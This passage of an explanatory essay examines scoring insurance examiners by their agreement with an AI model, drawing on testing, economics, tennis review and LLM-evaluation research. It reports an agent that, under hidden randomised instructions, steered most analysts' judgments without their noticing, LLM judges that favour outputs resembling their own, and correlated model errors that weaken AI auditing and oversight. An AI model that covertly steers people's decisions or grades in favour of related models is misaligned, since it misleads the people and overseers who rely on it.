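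The researchers also corrected labels in a separate set of 1,251 records used to test the model. Among the ten records where the model and the screeners diverged most, the reviewer sided with the model on eight and with the screeners on two. The researchers changed those eight labels and used the result as their new gold standard. The original model's accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.2%, although the model had not changed. The eight corrections may all be right, and the increase is small. But this is discrepant analysis, which rechecks only disagreements, so it could only have raised the model's score or left it unchanged.

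The rules for moderating online posts may allow more than one decision. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work for Reddit, compared a model's decisions to remove or approve Reddit posts with past decisions by human moderators. They did not use the results to moderate anything. In one sample of 19,899 decisions, they analysed 6,760 disagreements and classed 1,311 of the disagreements (19.4%) as errors by the model. In the other 80.6%, they judged that the written rules could support the model's decision. Sometimes the moderator had applied an unwritten norm, and sometimes the rules could support either choice.

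The adjudicator was another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It received the post, the rules and the first model's decision, and had to say whether the decision followed from the rules. That standard is easier to meet than being right, and a defensible decision by the first model doesn't make the moderator wrong. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge the concern that their figures just reflect the adjudicator's preferences. They asked 121 people to rate 30 cases, and the ratings correlated with the adjudicator's at 0.66, which is encouraging but leaves room for disagreement. The adjudicator wasn't very consistent on difficult cases either. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of them chosen because its verdicts had been unstable. In 44 of the cases, it called the decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of the runs. The 19.4% is therefore a rough estimate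 of how often the first model broke the rules, and doesn't measure how often the moderators were right.

The study has better evidence that vague rules produce some of the ambiguity. For 37,286 decisions from the forum AskReddit, the researchers gave the adjudicator either the headings of the forum's rules or their full text, with exceptions and examples. With only the headings, it judged that 18.2% of decisions could have gone either way, compared with 7.4% with the full text. An insurer whose examiners and model repeatedly disagree about slow leaks might need a clearer definition of a slow leak more than a better examiner.

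O'Herlihy and Català also had the adjudicator examine cases on which the moderators and the model agreed. They estimated that about 6% of the model's decisions matched the moderator's but had no support in the rules. The adjudicator's weaknesses affect this estimate too, but an audit of only the disagreements would have missed all of these cases.

### How ETS used software to check essay raters

ETS, the testing organisation, used a method called check scoring to compare human raters with software without counting the software's score towards the result. It applied this to essays on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. A person and a program called e-rater both scored each essay. As Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) explain in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*, the person's score stood if the two scores were close. If they were too far apart, a second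 person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. If those differed by more than a point, ETS obtained another human score.

Check scoring removes the circularity from the final score. Suppose a rater correctly gives an original but oddly written essay a 5 and e-rater gives it a 2. Because the scores differ so much, ETS has a second person read the essay, and if that person also gives it a 5, the final score stays a 5. If the rater were graded on agreement with e-rater, the correct 5 would have lost them a point.

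The method can work better when the software is worse. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, biased e-rater to simulate training it on a weaker group of test takers. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed more closely with those from all-human scoring, probably because the biased software disagreed with raters more often, so more essays got a second reader. In an insurer's review, by contrast, the examiner sees the model's answer and may adopt it, so a worse model can lead directly to worse decisions.

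E-rater's score never entered the average, but it determined which human mistakes could be corrected, because ETS had a second person read an essay only when the rater and e-rater disagreed. If both gave a high score to a long, fluent essay that never addressed the question, the rater's score stood and nobody else read the essay. A harsh rater's mistakes would also tend to go uncorrected on essays that e-rater scored harshly.

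For the same reason, the final scores would be a poor standard for evaluating e-rater. E-rater's score had determined which essays received another reading, an arrangement the FDA warns about in medical tests. If a rater's mistaken score was far from e-rater's correct one, the second reading would usually move the final score towards e-rater's, and if the rater and e-rater made the same mistake, the final score would match e-rater's anyway.

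ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman later argued, in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017), for combining human and machine scores instead of using check scoring. The current rule for the GRE is less clear. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) says that e-rater scores are used in evaluating essays, but doesn't explain how they are combined with human scores. PrepScholar's test-preparation guide, *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, reports that ETS averages the human and machine scores when they closely agree and uses two human scores when they don't. PrepScholar isn't an official source, and its description still refers to two essays, although the test has had only one since September 2023.

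On the TOEFL, ETS's test of English, the software's own scores count. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) says that an AI engine scores the speaking and writing responses, and that people oversee its scores and provide the ratings used to train it. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025) says that human raters step in when the engine's confidence is low or it has difficulty with a response.

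That rule would miss a response that the engine scored wrongly but with high confidence, so ETS also has certified raters regularly review a random sample. In a separate evaluation, two people scored 1,914 writing responses and 1,521 speaking responses chosen at random. For writing, the engine's scores correlated with the average of the two human scores at 0.86, and the two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.85. For speaking, the figures were 0.89 and 0.96. The comparison somewhat favours the engine, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual errors, but the engine's correlation for speaking was still lower than the one between the two people.

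## How reviewers decide when agreement is scored

So far, the examiner has decided her claims the same way whatever her manager measures. But if her bonus depends on her agreement rate, she has a reason to decide differently. Economists studied a similar problem in the early 1990s, with a human supervisor in place of the model.

### The theory of yes-men

Suppose a firm asks a worker to find out what a repair will cost. It wants to reward careful work, but it won't learn the true cost in time to pay for accuracy. The supervisor has a rough estimate, however, so the firm can pay the worker for coming close to that. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. The model works as follows:

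1. The worker decides how much effort to make. More effort produces a more accurate estimate.
2. The supervisor makes a separate estimate, which also contains some error.
3. The firm pays the worker more if the report is close to the supervisor's estimate. This rewards effort, because two accurate estimates of the same thing tend to be close.
4. Before reporting, the worker gets a hint of what the supervisor thinks, perhaps from a remark in a meeting.
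5. The worker reports the figure most likely to match the supervisor's, which lies somewhere between the worker's own estimate and the hint.

The worker needn't be a flatterer by nature. The pressure to conform comes from the firm's own attempt to reward effort.

A simplified version shows how far the worker will shade the report. Assume that all errors are independent and normally distributed, that nobody has any earlier information about the cost, and that pay falls with the square of the gap between the report and the supervisor's estimate. Let W be the variance of the worker's error, S the variance of the supervisor's, and H the variance of the hint's error as a guide to the supervisor's estimate. The best-paid report gives the hint a weight of:

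(W + S) / (W + S + H)

A worker who only wanted to get the cost right would also pay attention to the hint, since the supervisor knows something about repairs, but would give it a smaller weight:

W / (W + S + H)

If the three variances are equal, these weights are two-thirds and one-third. Suppose the worker's own estimate is $12,000 and the hint suggests that the supervisor's is $9,000. A worker who wants to be accurate reports $11,000, while one who wants to maximize expected pay reports $10,000. The hint also weakens the reward for effort. With equal variances, a slight improvement in the worker's own estimate raises expected pay by only a ninth as much as it would without the hint.

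If the supervisor's estimate is displayed at the top of the file, the hint contains no error, so H is zero and the weight on the hint is one. The best-paid report is then $9,000, whatever the worker has found out. A better estimate earns nothing extra, so the pay scheme no longer gives the worker any reason to look at the repair. The kitchen examiner is in this position if the insurer scores her against the recommendation on her screen. The displayed figure is still useful information, since someone who wanted to be right and was as accurate as the supervisor would use it and report $10,500. The worker's own information becomes worthless to her because she is paid to match the displayed figure.

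Real examiners have other motives, such as professional pride or sympathy for a policyholder. The theory therefore predicts that they will lean towards the recommendation, not that they will always follow it. The tendency should be stronger when the score matters more to them relative to their other motives.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in exchange for honest reports. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue that directly monitoring supervisors' decisions can turn them into yes-men too, and that firms may instead make pay less sensitive to performance. An insurer that paid examiners a flat salary would lose one way of encouraging them to work hard, but it could take their overrides as their real opinions.

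### Paying examiners to agree with each other

The insurer might try to avoid this problem by leaving the model out of the score and comparing examiners with one another. Computer scientists have designed many payment schemes of this kind, called peer prediction, for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. One use is peer grading, in which students on a large course mark each other's essays.

The simplest scheme rewards two people when their answers match. They can then get the full reward by always giving the same answer, so better schemes subtract the agreement that would occur regardless of the case. Suppose the insurer has several examiners decide each claim, and compares each examiner with a randomly chosen colleague. The examiner scores one point if the two match on the same claim, minus the rate at which their answers match on different claims. If everyone denies every claim, their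 answers match as often on different claims as on the same one, so everyone scores zero.

Take examiners like the one in the running example, who are right on 95% of claims and make independent errors, and a model that is right on 90%. Suppose also that the examiners and the model each deny half of all claims. An examiner can judge her claims or copy the recommendations, and so can her colleague. Her average score per claim is:

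| | Colleague judges | Colleague copies |
|---|---|---|
| She judges | 0.405 | 0.36 |
| She copies | 0.36 | 0.50 |

If a reviewer's colleagues judge their claims themselves, she does best by judging hers too, provided she would do the extra work for a gain of 0.045 points. This is the behavior that the designers of peer prediction want. But if all the reviewers copy the model's recommendation, they score higher and do less work. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't fix this, because the recommendation changes from claim to claim, so reviewers who copy it agree far more often on the same claim than on different ones.

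Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is general. They consider payment schemes that use only people's reports and don't require advance knowledge of how those people's observations are distributed. For every such scheme, there are circumstances in which everyone would be better off reporting something easy to see, such as an essay's length or grammatical errors in peer grading, than doing the work. Suppose the easy observation follows the same statistical pattern across people as careful judgement does. The scheme can't distinguish the two, so it pays the same for both, but careful judgement takes more effort.

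People don't always coordinate on the easy observation. Gao and colleagues note that participants in several peer prediction experiments reported truthfully, while those in a 2014 experiment colluded on uninformative answers. Students would also have to guess which feature of an essay their classmates will use, but examiners wouldn't, because the insurer shows them all the same recommendation.

Scoring examiners on agreement with the model is worse in this respect than peer prediction. The examiner is always in the right-hand column of the table, because matching the model earns the same score as matching a colleague who always copies it. Her score no longer depends on what anyone else does, and judging the claims herself never scores higher than copying.

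Gao and colleagues favour having a trusted person evaluate a random share of the cases, scoring people against those evaluations, and paying a flat amount for the rest. They prove that, for all the schemes they knew of and under fairly natural conditions, adding peer comparisons on the unchecked cases doesn't reduce the amount of checking needed. It may increase it, because the checks would then have to outweigh the rewards people get from copying together.

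### What a 95% target does to the examiner

In the running example, the examiner overrides the model on 140 of 1,000 claims. Of these overrides, 95 correct the model and 45 are mistakes, so her agreement rate is 86% and her accuracy is 95%. If her manager sets a target of 95% agreement, she can override the model only 50 times and has to give up 90 overrides. The effect on her accuracy depends on which ones she gives up:

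| Overrides given up | Correct overrides left | Mistaken overrides left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no target) | 95 | 45 | 95% |
| All the mistaken ones, then 45 correct ones | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| 90 at random | 34 | 16 | 91.8% |
| 90 correct ones | 5 | 45 | 86% |

Even if she could identify all her mistakes, her accuracy would stay the same. She would gain 45 right decisions by dropping the mistaken overrides, then lose 45 by giving up correct ones to meet the target. A 90% target would let her keep all 95 correct overrides and five mistaken ones, for an accuracy of 99%, but only if she could tell correct overrides from mistaken ones that well. If she gave up overrides at random to meet it, her accuracy would fall to 93.6%.

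She could give them up more or less at random without intending to. Suppose she handles 40 claims a day over the 25-day period. She works as usual until she uses up her 50 overrides, after about nine days, then accepts every recommendation until the period ends. Her accuracy is 95% for the first nine days and 90% after that, or 91.8% overall. A policyholder's chance of a proper review would depend on the date.

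A more careful examiner would save her overrides for the claims she feels sure about. Suppose she is confident about 60 of her 140 overrides, and 54 of those are right. She doubts the other 80, of which 41 are right. If she drops all the doubtful ones and ten of the confident ones, her accuracy falls only to about 94%. She also no longer has to argue over 80 claims she was getting right about half the time. The target therefore does little harm if an examiner can tell which of her judgements are likely to be right.

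However, the reviewer may first give up the overrides that take the most work, and these may also be her best. Suppose 60 of her correct overrides depend on what policyholders tell her by phone, and she stops making those calls. If she gives up the other 30 at random, she keeps about 22 correct overrides and 28 mistaken ones. Her accuracy is then 89.4%, so the insurer would do slightly better by following the model without her.

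The reviewer could also exceed the 95% target by accepting every recommendation, and finish work early. These calculations assume that she cares enough about the claims to use all her remaining overrides. Under naviHealth's target, case managers had a similar choice about whose stays to cut short.

### Tennis umpires under review

Professional tennis offers unusually good evidence of how machine review changes the way people make decisions. In March 2006, the men's tour began letting players challenge an umpire's call using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed. If Hawk-Eye contradicts the call, everyone in the stadium can see the mistake on a screen.

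*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' first calls in 109 matches before players could challenge with those in 589 matches afterwards. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could check calls from both periods, including those nobody challenged. They treated Hawk-Eye as correct, which is reasonable given its reported average error of 3.6 millimetres.

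After the change, umpires called more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls equally close on the inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Across all calls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 points lower, but this isn't statistically significant. There is therefore better evidence that umpires changed which mistakes they made than that they made fewer.

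The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call causes more trouble than a wrong "in" call. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye reverses the call, the point ends with a clear winner. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire has to decide whether the other player could have returned the ball, and the players may dispute that decision. Within a match, umpires also became less likely to repeat whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and this shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

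Umpires shifted towards calling balls in, even though players got 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls corrected under review and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. So the umpires don't seem to have been simply minimising reversals. An insurer that audits decisions with a model could see a similar effect. If reversing a payment means asking a policyholder for money back, while reversing a denial only means paying late, examiners may start denying more of the doubtful claims, even though the audit counts both mistakes equally.

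The tournaments didn't adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues kept only tournaments with matches from both periods, the shift in errors was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. But they also cite studies of baseball's 2026 challenge system that found that umpires adjusted their decisions within games.

Unlike the examiner, the umpires made each call before Hawk-Eye's answer appeared, so they couldn't copy it, and they weren't evaluated with Hawk-Eye data for the first couple of years. Even without a score, they changed their calls because of what happened on the court when Hawk-Eye's answer differed from theirs.

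### How far people follow a model without a score

Some people would follow a model closely even if nobody measured their agreement with it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent (a program that can carry out a task in several steps). Anthropic summarises the trial in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

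The analysts estimated the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it. They had to make four decisions about method, each between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

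The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Our examiner agrees with her model at the same rate, but mostly because both are usually right. That can't explain the analysts' agreement, because the agent's preference was set by a coin flip. Analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it only 50% of the time. The observed rate is what we would expect if the agent had determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts had ignored it in the rest.

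Analysts who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side than if it agreed with them. Its effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. But the agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four choices of method. In an exploratory analysis, its preferences on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

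Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't reveal how much it influenced them. A manager who asked examiners whether they had really thought about each claim would have the same problem.

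Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. An analyst with no strong view might sensibly accept a good argument for either one, and Herdağdelen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. People might resist more if the agent were plainly wrong. The trial was also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Working with the agent had clear benefits, too. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

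*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people correct a machine that is wrong, in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. Some saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what mark the work should get.

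When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average. Teachers who thought it came from AI deferred to it more and ended up about 0.3 points further away, a 22% larger gap. When the suggested mark was too generous, the supposed source made no statistically significant difference. Monash University's title, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the results support.

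A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been three points from the fair mark. Most of the remaining error occurred whichever label the teachers saw, so much of the problem may come from seeing any suggested mark. The teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting ticks on a checklist. An examiner deciding whether a leak was slow has no checklist, and might defer to the recommendation more, or might trust her own judgement more because the question is hard.

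People don't always defer to a model, however. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. An agreement score might help such reviewers by pushing them to give the model more weight, but it could also push them to give it too much. As in the theory of yes-men, they would score highest by always following any recommendation they can see.

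Expertise may protect people from following a model too readily, though the evidence is mixed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often broke the task up and examined the agent's output. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Scoring the hiring test by how much people finished would have favoured those who delegated more over the more careful experts.

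### How an experiment could test the score itself

None of these experiments compared people graded on their agreement with a model with people who weren't. They show that people often follow a model even when they aren't scored, and the tennis study shows that umpires adjust to being reviewed, but none of them measures how much an agreement score would change an examiner's decisions. The prediction that a score would make her defer more rests mainly on theory, with some support from the accounts of a few former naviHealth employees.

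Almog and colleagues cite two studies that come closer. In a 2025 experiment by David Almog, people used AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, perhaps because they thought relying on it looked bad, and they also performed worse. A manager who rewards agreement would encourage the opposite, so the experiment supports the idea that people change how much they use a model when someone is watching, but not the specific prediction about agreement scores. The other study, by Albright, found that a recommendation of leniency affected judges' bail decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk stayed the same. One explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a release went badly. An examiner might value that protection too, with or without a bonus.

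An insurer could test the score's effect by telling a random half of its examiners that agreement will count in their appraisals. It would give both groups claims with known answers, including some where the model's recommendation is wrong, and compare how many of those errors each group corrects. If the examiners who were told responded to a 95% target by giving up overrides at random, as in the running example, they would correct about 34 of every 100 model errors instead of 95, so a few dozen such claims in each group would reveal the difference. The insurer would also need claims where the recommendation is right, to see whether the score also reduces mistaken overrides.

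## Auditing reviewers with a second model

An insurer could have a second model, the auditor, decide each claim after the examiner has finished with it, and score her against the auditor instead of the model whose recommendation she read. She can't copy the auditor's answer because she never sees it. Whether she still gets credit for copying the first model's mistakes depends on how the auditor decides those claims.

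In the running example, the first model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and the examiner rightly corrects 95 of them. An auditor identical to the first model would mark all 95 corrections as errors. An auditor that is right on 90% of claims, with errors independent of the first model's, would mark 10% of the corrections as errors, or 9.5 on average. If it had the same accuracy but repeated the first model's error 60% of the time, it would mark 57 as errors on average.

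An auditor avoids the circularity if it is wrong no more often on the first model's errors than on other claims. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this, since both auditors in the example are right on 90% of claims. Its average accuracy across all the first model's errors can also mislead. An auditor might mistake burst pipes for slow leaks, as the first model does, but be unusually accurate on the first model's other errors. Its errors could then look independent overall, even though it marked down every examiner who understood burst pipes.

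### When copying stops paying

If the examiner judges every claim, she scores 86% against either auditor, the same as against the first model. All three models are right on 90% of claims, and her errors are independent of theirs. The scores diverge when she starts accepting recommendations unread:

| Share of claims accepted unread | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of her decisions | 95% | 92.5% | 90% |
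| Score against the first model | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Score against an auditor that repeats 60% of its errors | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Score against an auditor with independent errors | 86% | 84% | 82% |

With an independent auditor, copying the first model lowers the examiner's score, even though the auditor is less accurate than she is. Copying still raises her score with the other auditor, but by less than before. In this example, an examiner who accepts everything outscores one who reads every file if the auditor repeats more than 30 of the first model's 100 errors.

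An insurer that knows both models are right on 90% of claims can compare their answers for an early warning that they share errors. On yes/no claims, the two models would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent, and 92% if one repeated 60% of the other's errors.

### What makes two models err alike

The easiest way to lose independence is to show the auditor the first model's answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that showing language models earlier wrong answers could steer them into mistakes, even on problems they otherwise solved confidently. Performance on a problem without those answers was a poor predictor of how well GPT-4.1 resisted them, but a fairly good one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An insurer can easily remove the first model's recommendation from the auditor's file, but it would also have to remove that model's summary of the claim and any wording the examiner copied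 from it.

Shared instructions can lead two models to make the same mistake. If both prompts define a slow leak badly, both models may deny the same burst-pipe claims. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a related effect within a single model. When the model answered each question independently, Ali detected no tendency for particular questions to go right or wrong together. That tendency appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples.

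Using two models from the same developer also makes shared errors more likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% on Helm, where it would give 33%. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm.

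Helm's 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it differs from the 60% in the running example. On a yes/no claim, two wrong answers are always the same, so the insurer needs to know how often the auditor is wrong when the first model is wrong. For settlement amounts, it also matters whether the two models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often that happens among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, and the insurer could use a similar measure.

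Two models with different brand names may be the same model. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

One possible hidden connection is that one model learned from the other's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, then trained a copy of a smaller model on each set. GPT-4o and Gemini next judged which of these two "students" answered new questions better. Each tended to favour its own student. The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average that both judges give that student, as a proportion of that average. It depended on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

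| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

The bias score was close to zero when Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead of Gemini. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers. They seem to have responded to style, since rewriting the answers to remove either their style or their formatting roughly halved the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini.

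Preference leakage is a bias toward familiar writing, which is different from repeating a mistake about a kitchen, so it matters most if the auditor grades written reasons. A related auditor might then score an examiner who left the first model's phrasing in her notes higher than a colleague who used her own words.

Even unrelated developers train their models on much of the same web text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) questioned models from four families on 300 writing systems and found that their answers deviated from base rates in almost the same directions. The study attributes this to the shared web text, though it can't rule out other causes. An insurer's models may also share more specific training data, such as a file of past claims that includes decisions examiners copied from an earlier model.

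### More accurate models share more of their errors

Choosing a better model as the auditor may not help, because better models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity with a version of error consistency, the form of kappa that adjusts for the two judges' accuracy. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to each possible answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

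They also gave nine models written answers from 39 models to judge without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

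Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a judge is also likely to underrate anyone more accurate than itself, because it gives no credit for a correct answer when its own answer is wrong. Even an independent auditor would underrate the examiner, scoring her at 86% when she is right on 95% of claims.

The closest match to the running example comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs where the preferred response was known. The three models were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, one repeats the other's errors this often:

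p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

Given the uncertainty in the correlation, this share could be anywhere from about 47% to 71%. Across the six frontier models in the study, pairs from different companies had errors about as strongly correlated as pairs from the same company. Claims models may behave differently, but an insurer that buys its two models from two leading companies shouldn't assume their errors are independent.

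Using a weaker model as the auditor doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of five small open-weight models. But the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs. On these figures, a small model would still repeat more than 40% of a frontier model's errors, and it would disagree with far more of an examiner's good decisions than a stronger one would.

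Better models do make fewer errors. By the same calculation, two of the small models would both be wrong on about 16% of pairs, compared with about 5% for two of the three strongest. An insurer that upgraded both models would probably have fewer errors that neither model caught, even if the second model caught a smaller share of the first model's errors.

Adding more auditors helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes with the same statistical value is:

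k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the main test the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagreed on these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

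### Are newer models more alike?

Newer models are usually more accurate, but the evidence that their errors become more similar with each generation is mixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models, such as the name of a colour or a language. Within six major developers' product lines, later releases tended to give more conventional answers, but the trend was modest. DeepSeek's models didn't follow it steadily, and Anthropic's followed it for nine releases and then stopped. The trend also isn't direct evidence of shared errors, because choosing a conventional colour isn't a mistake.

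*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found agreement between models from rival laboratories, but describes the trend across generations as only suggestive, because the newer models also differed in size and in whether their weights were public. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that models became less alike between 2024 and 2026 on three measures of how they write.

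How closely two models' errors match seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), errors by Claude and Gemini were almost uncorrelated across 62 tasks (0.12), while those of a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. But when *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts on 568 questions, Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Two models that make different errors on one task may make nearly the same errors on another, so an insurer would have to test its pair on its own claims.

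### AI reviewers of scientific papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on peer review, an open-ended task. The researchers collected human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms.

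Criticisms by two different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of comparisons, compared with 3% for two human reviewers and 5% for an AI and a human. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4, to identify matching criticisms, and corrected the results for its error rate on pairs they had labelled by hand.

Two reviewers may raise the same criticism because both noticed a real flaw, so overlap in criticisms doesn't necessarily mean overlap in errors. The researchers also limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, which may have pushed all three towards the most prominent issues. Still, the first AI reviewer added almost as much variety as another person would have, while the second and third added much less. By analogy, a model may be a useful check on an examiner who reads the files but a poor one on an examiner who copies another model.

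The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. No human had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they treated a field's normal practices as faults. A claims auditor could make the same kind of mistake if it lacked information about, say, how local plumbers usually describe a burst pipe.

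### Software that grades staff

British call centres show how auditing by software works when it affects pay. They have no first model whose errors the software could repeat. But a model's output is still the standard for the staff's work, and it matters whether anyone can correct that output.

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. Employers introduced the software to make assessment more consistent and objective. When every call is scored, a worker's assessment no longer depends on which calls a supervisor happens to hear, and recurring problems that require training are easier to spot.

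Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Managers and suppliers usually told staff that it analysed only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubted this and suspected that the software also responded to tone or accent and could disadvantage neurodivergent staff. The interviews can't establish whether it does. If it does, scoring every call wouldn't average out the bias, because it would affect all of a worker's calls.

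Workers in some of the call centres can ask a manager to review a call that scored badly, but in others this is difficult. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores and managers could correct them. That is evidence about how fair the system seems, not how accurate it is. Many managers also appeared to have a limited understanding of the scoring, which would make it hard for them to judge a challenge.

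*When Bots Evaluate Humans*, a study published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, gives some evidence that challenges can improve the software too. It examines the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia articles. Hill reports that the researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders over whether to approve the bot. ClueBot was catching about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but it could also overrule editors acting in good faith.

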